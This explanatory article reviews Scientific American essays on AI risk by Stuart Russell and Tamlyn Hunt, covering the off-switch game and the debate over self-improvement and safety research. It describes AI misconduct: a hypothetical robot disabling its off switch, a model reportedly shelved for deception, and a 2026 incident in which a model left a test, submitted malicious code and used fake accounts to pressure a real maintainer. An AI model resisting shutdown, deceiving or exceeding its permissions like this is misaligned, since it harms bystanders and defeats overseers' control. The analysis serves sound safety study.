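# Scientific American Opinion Articles Warning That Advanced AI May Be Extremely Dangerous

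## The magazine's opinion articles and Stuart Russell's 2016 essay

Scientific American, the US popular science magazine, has published a small group of signed articles warning that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote most of them. The best known is *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous—Whether It's Conscious or Not*, from May 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made much of the same case in the magazine in June 2016, in a short essay titled *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, which also proposed a way to avoid the danger.

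### How the opinion section works

The magazine calls Hunt's pieces opinion and analysis articles. Outside authors write these articles, and each ends with a notice that the views in it "are not necessarily those of Scientific American". In its *Submission Instructions*, the magazine invites pitches from "informed observers and scholars at all levels" and from policy professionals in government and nonprofits. Articles run to about 1,000 words. Authors must state a clear view and support their claims with evidence, generally published research or observations grounded in research. They must also disclose conflicts of interest and may not use a ghostwriter. The editors edit every article before publication.

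Kenneth Silber fact-checked Hunt's 2023 article for the magazine and described the job in *The Specter of Conscious Machines* (2023), a column for the website Splice Today. He wrote that a checker guards against factual errors and omissions but does not have to find the argument compelling. Silber thought one of Hunt's analogies was insufficient and got a partial rewrite, but accepted that Hunt could defend the point as opinion.

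A Scientific American editor told Freedom With Writing, a site for freelance writers, that the magazine's opinion section is on its website, while the print edition has a couple of columns by experts. Consistent with this, the page for Hunt's 2023 article carries an opinion notice and doesn't mention a print issue. Russell's essay appeared in print, on page 58 of the June 2016 issue, and its web page has no opinion notice. It is still one researcher's signed view rather than an editorial, and Russell writes "I believe" in the important places.

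### The terms, and two columns from 2015

Several terms recur throughout. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to predict and produce language; ChatGPT runs on one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that roughly matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Consciousness is subjective experience, which differs from being intelligent or pursuing goals. A pause is a temporary or conditional halt to developing more powerful AI models.

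The rest of the vocabulary is older. It appeared in the sister magazine SA Mind in 2015, when the neuroscientist Christof Koch reviewed *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a column now titled *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Koch quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better one, which could do the same again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom's "control problem" is the question of how people could keep authority over the resulting machines. Many writers now speak of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals and conduct match what people want. The two problems differ, since people might in principle contain an AI whose goals are bad, but Hunt uses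 the terms interchangeably.

Koch thought some of the book absurd, such as the assumption that any superintelligence would spread through the whole universe, and stressed that AI was then far from general intelligence. But he wrote that the basic theory "should be taken seriously". Koch thought the danger came from a machine's ultimate goals, whatever its level of intelligence. For example, a fairly narrow program built to maximize investment returns whatever the consequences might start a war and profit from it. He left open whether it would matter if the machine felt anything.

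A Scientific American column from the same year, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, reported a similar warning from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI. Tegmark worried about software that improves itself every hour or every minute. As an example of a machine obeying an order too literally, he described a car that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and gets its passenger there "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit".

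### Russell's argument

Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard AI textbook. He did not object to AI itself. The only other piece on his Scientific American author page, also from June 2016, is about AI personal assistants and the good they might do.

Russell opens the essay by suggesting that if gorillas had somehow created human beings, they would probably now wish they hadn't. The comparison gives a reason for unease but no mechanism, so he next asks what exactly the problem is. His answer is that an AI may become extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. He dismisses as "just silly" Hollywood's theory that machine consciousness will arise, turn evil and send out armies of killer robots. Russell takes his point about mistaken goals from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and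 communication in animals and machines. Wiener wrote in 1960 that people who cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it is running need to be certain that the purpose they gave it is the one "which we really desire".

The magazine had therefore already published the argument that AI could be dangerous without consciousness when Hunt put it in a headline seven years later. Russell attributed the danger to highly competent systems pursuing badly chosen goals.

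Russell argues that a machine might prevent people from correcting the mistake by turning it off. His example is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives, so any plan that removes that possibility scores better by the robot's only measure, even if an interruption was unlikely. The task itself therefore gives the robot "a strong incentive" to disable its off switch, or to get rid of whoever might press it, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

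Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, often said the opposite, that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless engineers build one in. Russell quoted that view in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum, and replied that the drive will arise anyway as a subgoal of almost any objective. His logic is right if the robot can foresee the shutdown and act to prevent it, and if its goal is strong enough to outweigh everything else it has been built to respect. The coffee example meets the second condition by making coffee the robot's sole objective. At least the first condition becomes easier to meet as machines become more capable.

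Russell also responds briefly to other proposals for avoiding the danger. Some researchers would seal a superintelligent machine behind a firewall and only ask it questions, but he observes that nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans. Others expected people and machines to work safely in teams, which he thinks is impossible unless the machines share human goals. To those who said superintelligence would never come, he replies with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, one day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it is not evidence that superintelligence will arrive by any particular date.

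### Why uncertainty protects the off switch

Russell's remedy is to change what engineers build. He proposes three principles:

1. The machine's only purpose is to realize human values as far as possible. It has no purpose of its own.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those values are, and may never become completely certain.
3. The machine learns about them by observing the choices people make.

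The third principle draws on inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program infers goals from behavior. For example, a robot that watches someone's morning routine can infer that coffee matters to people. Russell replaced "values" with "preferences" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and he repeats that wording in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

The first two principles together are meant to keep a robot from resisting being switched off. If a robot wants only what is good for people and knows it may be mistaken about what that is, it can take a person's reaching for the off switch as evidence that the person has seen something wrong with its plan. Stopping is then the better outcome by the robot's own standard.

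Suppose a robot is considering an action that it estimates has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot announces the plan and waits, an owner who knows the true value will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch working and waiting for the owner to decide.

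Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this into a theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell is one of the four authors, and the paper cites his essay for the coffee argument. The robot has the same three options as in the example, and the theorem concerns the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two. If the human is perfectly rational, that advantage equals the smaller of the expected gain from cases where the action is good (here 6) and the expected harm from cases where it is bad (here 8). The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both kinds of case, even if the robot is highly confident that its plan is good.

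The robot benefits from waiting only because of what the human knows. If the human presses the switch at random, waiting amounts to choosing randomly between acting and stopping, and the robot can do at least as well by picking the better option itself.

### Where the argument fails

Real people fall somewhere between random and perfect, and the result weakens quickly once they make mistakes. The table extends the example with the same payoffs of +10 and −20. Its last column gives the highest error rate at which waiting is no worse than the alternatives, assuming the human stops good actions and allows bad ones at the same rate.

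| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Highest tolerable human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | about 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | about 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The bottom row matches a general result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human. If it is certain that the action is good and the human might err at all, its best move is to bypass the switch.

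"The Off-Switch Game" gives a formula for the advantage of waiting when the robot's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve: Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C). μ is the robot's average estimate of that value, and the variance σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to permit the action as its true value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's judgment, and the second is what it would lose if the human's interruptions were unrelated to the action's value.

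Sometimes a machine should ignore the human. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. Uncomfortably, a machine far more capable than people might treat adults like the toddler, and the mathematics would support it.

The second and third principles also conflict. The robot is supposed to learn, but as it learns it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. Russell's remark that it may never reach complete certainty is true but does not help much, because the table shows that 99 percent certainty is already enough to cause trouble with a human who errs one time in twenty. He concedes in the essay that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, but he treats this as a difficulty for learning their values, although it is also a difficulty for the off switch.

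Designers also cannot simply make the robot very unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding artificial doubt makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose among. They also note that their game makes the human's decision the only source of information about what the human wants. With another source, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any pattern of robot belief and human error, on the ground that the original's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

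All of this assumes that the robot's only aim is to benefit humans. The theorem does not show how to build such a robot.

### "Probably decades"

Russell's 2016 essay ended hopefully. He wrote that solving the safety problem well enough to proceed seemed "feasible but not easy", and that there were "probably decades" to plan. He expected the huge written and filmed record of human life to help, because machines could learn from it what people care about. He also expected the market to help, because one domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would put the whole industry out of business.

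Ten years later he relies much less on the market. In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the dangers but are racing anyway, as reported in The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026). He said governments that let them "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" were failing in their duty. He wants companies to prove that their systems are safe before release, as aircraft makers must, though he admitted in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for a plane.

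In an October 2026 interview, Russell said that a machine that knows exactly what people want is unattainable, according to a Ukrainian report of the conversation, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He had said nearly the same in 2016, in his second principle, though the interview's headline, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, may read as a retreat from the essay's optimism. The interview ran in The Information, a technology news site, a week after OpenAI scrapped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because tests had shown the model to be deceptive. Russell still recommends machines that remain uncertain about their goals, as he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR in an interview summarized in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

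The robot in Russell's 2016 essay would keep its off switch intact because it stood to benefit. He now puts more emphasis on guarding against machines that were not built on his principles. In the ERR interview, he called for a universal shutdown mechanism based on a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

There is little on record about when Russell expects AGI. Stellar Moments, a site that summarizes podcasts, reported him as saying in February 2026 that AGI was still several major breakthroughs away, without giving a date. He also has a nearer-term fear that does not depend on AGI. Daily Baltic reported that he warned in November that within a year, freely downloadable models could be powerful enough to help users make biological weapons once they had removed the safeguards.

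## Tamlyn Hunt's 2023 argument that AI is dangerous without consciousness

The dangers of AI were already front-page news when Hunt's article came out. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. Soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google so that he could warn about the technology. Hunt opens with Hinton's remark that he used to think AI smarter than people was "way off" and no longer does.

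Hunt came to AI from outside the field. He describes himself in the article as a consciousness researcher and, according to Scientific American, has written many papers on electromagnetic effects in consciousness. He also discloses that he signed the open letter, which almost 28,000 people had signed by then, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

### From chatbots to an enforced pause

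Hunt's argument has six steps:

1. Large language models are improving extremely fast, as GPT-4's exam results show.
2. This pace will soon produce AGI.
3. AGI will improve itself without human help, much as Google's program AlphaZero taught itself chess. This may be only a few years away, or may already have begun.
4. Self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, which will foresee and defeat every defense that people can devise, including the off switch.
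5. People will lose control. The AI could manipulate them, act through computer networks and eventually act through robots, and humanity may not survive.
6. People should therefore stop developing models more powerful than GPT-4 while they still can. Training such models takes huge server farms, which governments can shut down, "with force if required".

The phrase about force is Hunt's own. The open letter asked for a public and verifiable pause, backed by governments if necessary.

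The fourth step is the weakest. Hunt defines superintelligence as AI that can surpass humans in a broad range of activities, but then treats it as able to overcome anything, adding, "This is what it means to be superintelligent." That doesn't follow from his definition. He compares people trying to control a superintelligence to a newborn playing chess against a grandmaster. But even a grandmaster can lose to a decent amateur when starting without a queen, and people choose what an AI starts with, including its hardware, its permissions and the systems it can reach. The control problem is the question of whether that advantage would be enough.

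Hunt's speed estimates are also inconsistent. He says a superintelligence could do in about one second what would take 100 software engineers a year or more. If each engineer works 2,000 hours a year, that is at least 720 million seconds of work. A few paragraphs later he says the machine would think a million times faster than people, and at that speed the same project would take at least twelve minutes. Either speed would be astonishing, but Hunt gives no source for the figures. He also applies the one-second estimate to designing an advanced airplane, although faster thinking would not shorten wind tunnel tests or test flights.

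### Why the nuclear bomb is a poor comparison

Hunt argues that AI can be dangerous without being conscious, just as a nuclear bomb can kill millions "without any consciousness whatsoever". He is responding to people who are reassured that language models lack consciousness and so are less likely to break free of their programming. He agrees that the models of 2023 are probably not conscious.

Hunt's comparison to a bomb shows only that an unconscious object can kill, which nobody doubts. He fears an AI that outwits the people trying to stop it, but a bomb does not resist the person who disarms it. To resist, a system must predict what people will do and choose actions that achieve its goal anyway. Hunt needed to show that a system can do this without having experiences.

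Silber, the fact-checker, raised this objection before publication. A bomb "has no capacity to outwit people into making it explode", he wrote in Splice Today, and he wanted to know why an AI could manipulate people without being conscious. He got a rewrite, probably the sentence in which Hunt says that AI might use nuclear bombs directly or, more likely, "through manipulated human intermediaries". That sentence explains how the bombs might go off, but not why AI could manipulate people without being conscious.

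AlphaZero, which Hunt discusses in the same article, is a better example. It anticipates its opponent's defenses and overcomes them, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Chess is much simpler than the real world, but AlphaZero shows that a machine can out-plan a resisting human without, as far as anyone can tell, experiencing the game. Russell's coffee robot, which disables its own off switch, similarly illustrates how a machine could resist human control without being conscious.

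Silber also had a doubt about motive. He imagined someone offering you a promotion, a raise and dinner dates with glamorous partners, on condition that you spend the rest of your life in a dreamless coma. He thought you would refuse, because the capacity to experience things seems integral to what people want. That may well be true of people, but a machine can pursue a goal in the sense that matters for safety if it reliably acts to bring something about, whether or not it would enjoy the result.

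Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, give a similar answer in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that consciousness may be part of how people steer the world while a machine does it some other way, just as a human arm needs blood but a robot arm works without it. They present this as their best guess and say the book's argument does not depend on it.

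### Whether consciousness would change the danger

The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, gives the argument that Hunt left out. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and treats it as a separate dimension from consciousness. If an existing AI were made conscious but no more intelligent, he argues, it would be no better at wiping out humanity than before. VanRullen also quotes Russell, who asked readers to suppose they had analyzed a program and found that running it would destroy the human race. Learning that the program would also be conscious, Russell argued, should not change their prediction.

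People who disagree about whether AI is conscious can still agree that it is dangerous. Hinton and Hunt are both worried, though Hinton, according to VanRullen, believes that current language models are already conscious, and Hunt thinks they probably aren't.

VanRullen allows for exceptions. A conscious AI might feel empathy for people and so be safer, though he notes that humans have caused most of the existential threats so far. Or some advanced abilities might be impossible without consciousness, in which case companies competing for those abilities would build conscious machines, perhaps without meaning to. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to rule out this last possibility, which would be a problem for Hunt's argument because an unconscious AI could then never become the superintelligence he describes.

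Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks consciousness could make AI more dangerous. In Nautilus the week after Hinton's departure, he agreed that intelligence and consciousness are very different, and doubted that AI would become conscious soon, if ever. But he argued that a conscious AI would be much harder to align, because it would have its own interests as well as those people gave it. He also warned that AI that only seems conscious could mislead people into trusting it too much, or into expecting it to behave like a conscious human.

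Russell's robot doesn't need to be conscious to acquire an aim that nobody gave it, so Seth's argument is no reason to think that unconscious AI is safe. The argument does count against Hunt's remark that debates about consciousness "really don't figure very much" in debates about AI safety. Hunt's headline is right as far as anyone can now tell, but consciousness could still affect how dangerous an AI is and how well people judge the danger.

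### The survey, the exam and the "sparks"

Hunt writes that "a 2023 survey of AI experts" found that 36 percent fear AI may cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The figure comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Stanford University's AI Index repeated the figure in 2023, which probably explains Hunt's date.

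Of the survey respondents who took a side, 36 percent agreed or weakly agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" comes from a short label in the paper that respondents never saw. Someone who put the chance at 2 percent could call it plausible without being very afraid. The question also did not mention loss of human control, so an automated weapons system that started a war by misreading a radar signal would count.

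Michael and colleagues also had a small sample of 327 researchers, about 5 percent of those eligible, and Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented. Yet the 36 percent may understate concern about AI in general, since some respondents said they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison than all-out nuclear war. Hunt could have used a result from the same survey that bears more directly on his argument, which is that 57 percent agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI. But only 17 percent thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in their field.

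Hunt's discussion of GPT-4 relies on a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which Alex Hanna and Emily Bender later attacked in the same magazine. He quotes it as finding "sparks of advanced general intelligence", but its title says "artificial", not "advanced". He accurately quotes its conclusion that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete version of AGI, but wrongly says this conclusion was based mainly on standardized tests. Bubeck's team based it on the breadth and depth of GPT-4's abilities in tasks they devised, partly because the model might have seen standard tests during training.

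OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, although Hunt's wording could lead readers to attribute the result to Microsoft. Hunt adds that the previous model was trained on a smaller data set, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much data it used for GPT-4.

Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, re-evaluated the percentile in a paper published in 2024. The 90th percentile seemed to depend on a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it the previous July. GPT-4 ranked much lower against other groups:

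| Comparison group | GPT-4's overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | — |
| July test takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Hunt's point about the pace of progress still holds, because GPT-4 was a large advance on its predecessor. But his figure made the model look like an outstanding candidate, when it was about average among people who had passed and wrote worse essays than most of them.

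### What AlphaZero had that AI research lacks

AlphaZero did train for nine hours, playing about 44 million games against itself on thousands of specialized processors. DeepMind's engineers wrote the learning algorithm, and the program used it to adjust the numbers in its neural network but did not redesign itself. Its playing strength rose steeply and then leveled off.

Chess is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The rules never change, a computer can simulate a game perfectly in moments, and every game ends in a clear win, loss or draw. An AI trying to build a better AI may need days of expensive computing to test one idea, and even then it may be unclear whether the idea was good.

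METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found evidence of this difference in November 2026. AI has advanced quickly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, much of AI research is coding, so Hunt's comparison with AlphaZero applies to part of it.

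### AI research in late 2026

Hunt expected AI to start improving itself within a few years, and in a limited sense it has. One measure of progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

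For real work rather than tests, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which noted that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

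People still supply much of the direction. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI staff discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans. But the staff said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examined whether AI assistance was speeding up progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This was not a controlled experiment, and the report disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

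A faster pace becomes an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the last. The waits shrink to 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, and in theory any number of improvements would arrive within five years of the start. If each takes 20 percent longer instead, because the easy discoveries are gone, the waits grow to 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows even with AI doing the research.

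Experts read the evidence differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more skeptical. He calculated that, at an 80 percent success rate, estimates based on METR's tests give time horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work.

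The labs did not adopt the pause that Hunt and the other signatories wanted in 2023, and they have since trained far more powerful models. Some of the people building these models now want to slow down too. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies in September 2026 to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

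### A model that attacked real people

AI models have shown some of the conduct Hunt predicted, though none has become the uncontrollable superintelligence he feared. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the simulation in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) said the attempt caused no real-world harm.

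The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that its grounds for thinking so were invalid. The model frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. AISI reported that telling the model the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Models from other companies gave similar results.

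This is better evidence for Hunt's view than the nuclear bomb example. Silber had asked why a machine would not need consciousness to manipulate people, and here a model tried to manipulate someone to achieve a goal. Nobody knows for certain whether Mythos 5 is conscious, but the investigators could see that it was dangerous without settling that question.

The incident also falls well short of Hunt's prediction. He expected a superintelligence to neutralize any defense "with ease", but AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. AISI discovered what the model had done, investigated, and tightened its security. It no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

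## Hunt's later articles and lawsuit against OpenAI

Scientific American has published four more articles about AI by Hunt since May 2023. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he criticized the people trying to make AI safe. It dates from the winter of 2023–24, since it looks back on November 2023 and refers to Google's chatbot as Bard, a name dropped in February 2024. *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* discusses a State Department report from February 2024 and came out later that year. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* appeared in the summer of 2025, after OpenAI first responded to Hunt's lawsuit and apparently before a judge ruled on it.

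The most recent article, *AI's Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*, looks back on 2025 and raises a different kind of concern, one that would apply even if people had AI perfectly under control. Hunt, a longtime advocate of solar power, fears that demand from AI data centers will grow faster than renewable energy, and he wants to slow or stop construction of the data centers.

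### Why Hunt opposes AI safety research

Hunt's case against safety research has five steps:

1. People cannot understand how AI works or predict what it will do, even when it is far short of superintelligence, so they have no hope of controlling smarter systems. Hunt takes this from a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility*.
2. Any safeguard can therefore be only probabilistic. It may be likely to work, but nobody can guarantee it.
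3. AGI will probably turn into superintelligence "essentially overnight", and a superintelligence will exploit any gap, however small. A safeguard that will probably work is not good enough.
4. Safety work therefore cannot succeed, but it encourages companies to keep building in the belief that somebody will find a solution in time. Hunt says this of executive orders and industry standards as well as research.
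5. The world should stop developing new frontier models, such as GPT-5, while it holds a debate about AI safety.

The first step treats prediction and control as the same thing. A bank can't predict which of its clerks will steal, but it can require two signatures for a large transfer. This works because a clerk usually can't forge the second signature or talk a colleague into giving it. A superintelligence might be able to do either, so the bank's method might fail against it, but that would be because of its abilities, not its unpredictability.

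Hunt's third step is more convincing. People fly in airliners, which also have only probabilistic safeguards, but nothing in an airliner searches for the weakest rivet. If a safeguard fails in one situation in a million, a machine that meets situations at random will rarely encounter that one, but a machine that searches for it may find it quickly.

Hunt treats control and alignment as one problem, so he misses that only an AI with bad goals has a reason to search for gaps in its controls. If researchers have a 90 percent chance of aligning an AI, the other 10 percent is the chance that its goals are bad. An AI with good goals would not use that 10 percent to escape. Hunt's point about gaps applies to containing an AI whose alignment has failed, or to an AI that behaves well only in the situations its training covered.

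The argument also depends on AI improving "overnight". If AI improves over months or years, people can find gaps in weaker models and close them before stronger ones arrive, as AISI did after Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Hunt wondered whether the sudden leap had already happened, citing reports about an OpenAI project called Q*. It had not, and although AI has advanced very fast since then, it has done so over nearly three years.

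Hunt raised his concern with Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI. Leike replied that there is "no 'perfect' in the real world", only good enough and not good enough, and that what counted as good enough would depend on how the technology developed. This is a reasonable answer if there is time to find out what is good enough. When Hunt asked what would happen if an intelligence explosion came before any strong solution, Leike replied, "You already know the answer to this question."

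### One percent or one in a trillion

Hunt relies on Yampolskiy's paper, but Yampolskiy does not share Hunt's conclusion. He agrees that solutions can only be probabilistic but thinks they may still be better than nothing. He told Hunt that safety work might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1 percent to maybe 2 percent. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

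A slim chance is better than none if somebody is going to build the AI anyway. Hunt's complaint, though, is that safety work makes building it more likely. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the risk be the chance B that someone builds a superintelligence, multiplied by the chance that it is misaligned:

Risk = B × (1 − A)

A is the chance that the AI is aligned. Suppose B is 50 percent without safety work. By Yampolskiy's figures, the risk is then 0.50 × 0.99 = 49.5 percent. Safety work lowers it to 0.50 × 0.98 = 49 percent if B stays the same. But if the research makes companies more confident and B rises to 52 percent, the risk becomes 0.52 × 0.98, or about 51 percent, which is higher than without safety work.

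The two effects cancel when B grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. So even on Yampolskiy's figures, safety work does more harm than good if it makes building the AI more than about 1 percent more likely (here, from 50 percent to just over 50.5). Hunt did not need a figure as large as a trillion to make his point, because doubling a very small chance of success hardly changes the chance of failure.

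The result changes a lot if safety work helps more. The increases in the last column are relative, so a 10 percent increase means a rise from, say, 50 percent to 55 percent.

| Chance of alignment without safety work | Chance with safety work | Increase in the chance of building that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 2 in a trillion | about 1 part in a trillion |
| 1% | 2% | about 1% |
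| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 400% |

No probability can exceed 100 percent, so some of these increases are impossible. If B starts at 50 percent, it can at most double, and research that raised the chance of alignment from 50 to 90 percent would reduce the risk however careless it made the companies. If someone is certain to build the AI with or without safety work, B cannot rise at all, and Yampolskiy's one extra percentage point would reduce the risk with no offsetting increase. Hunt's argument therefore works only if there is a real chance that nobody would build a superintelligence without safety research.

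Hunt doesn't estimate how much safety work encourages people to build advanced AI, though he had relevant evidence. He mentions that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to make AI safer, and both companies went on to lead the race. Leike had helped develop a way of training AI from human feedback, partly as safety research, and the technique later helped make ChatGPT useful enough for a mass market. But safety work can also make building advanced AI less likely, by finding evidence of danger that persuades companies or governments to stop.

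The model also treats every misaligned AI as a catastrophe, although people might contain one. Suppose safety research also cuts the chance that a misaligned AI escapes control from 90 to 60 percent. On Yampolskiy's alignment figures, the research then reduces the risk unless it makes building the AI more than about 52 percent more likely. Hunt would presumably answer that nobody can contain a superintelligence, so the chance of escape is 100 percent with or without the research.

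The model also leaves out the benefits of aligned AI and the harm people could do with it. Hunt thinks misuse by people is a more likely near-term danger than runaway AI, and better alignment could make misuse worse if it meant the AI faithfully served a malicious owner.

### Alignment training and pauses in 2026

Yampolskiy and Hunt were guessing, but researchers have since measured how well alignment training works on existing models, with mixed results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reported experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior to about zero on one test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training on cases much like those in the test improved test scores but not the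 results of separate audits.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

So alignment training can do more than teach a model to pass a test, but it leaves gaps of the kind Hunt worried about. The results do not settle his disagreement with Yampolskiy, because good behavior in today's models does not show how likely a superintelligence would be to be aligned.

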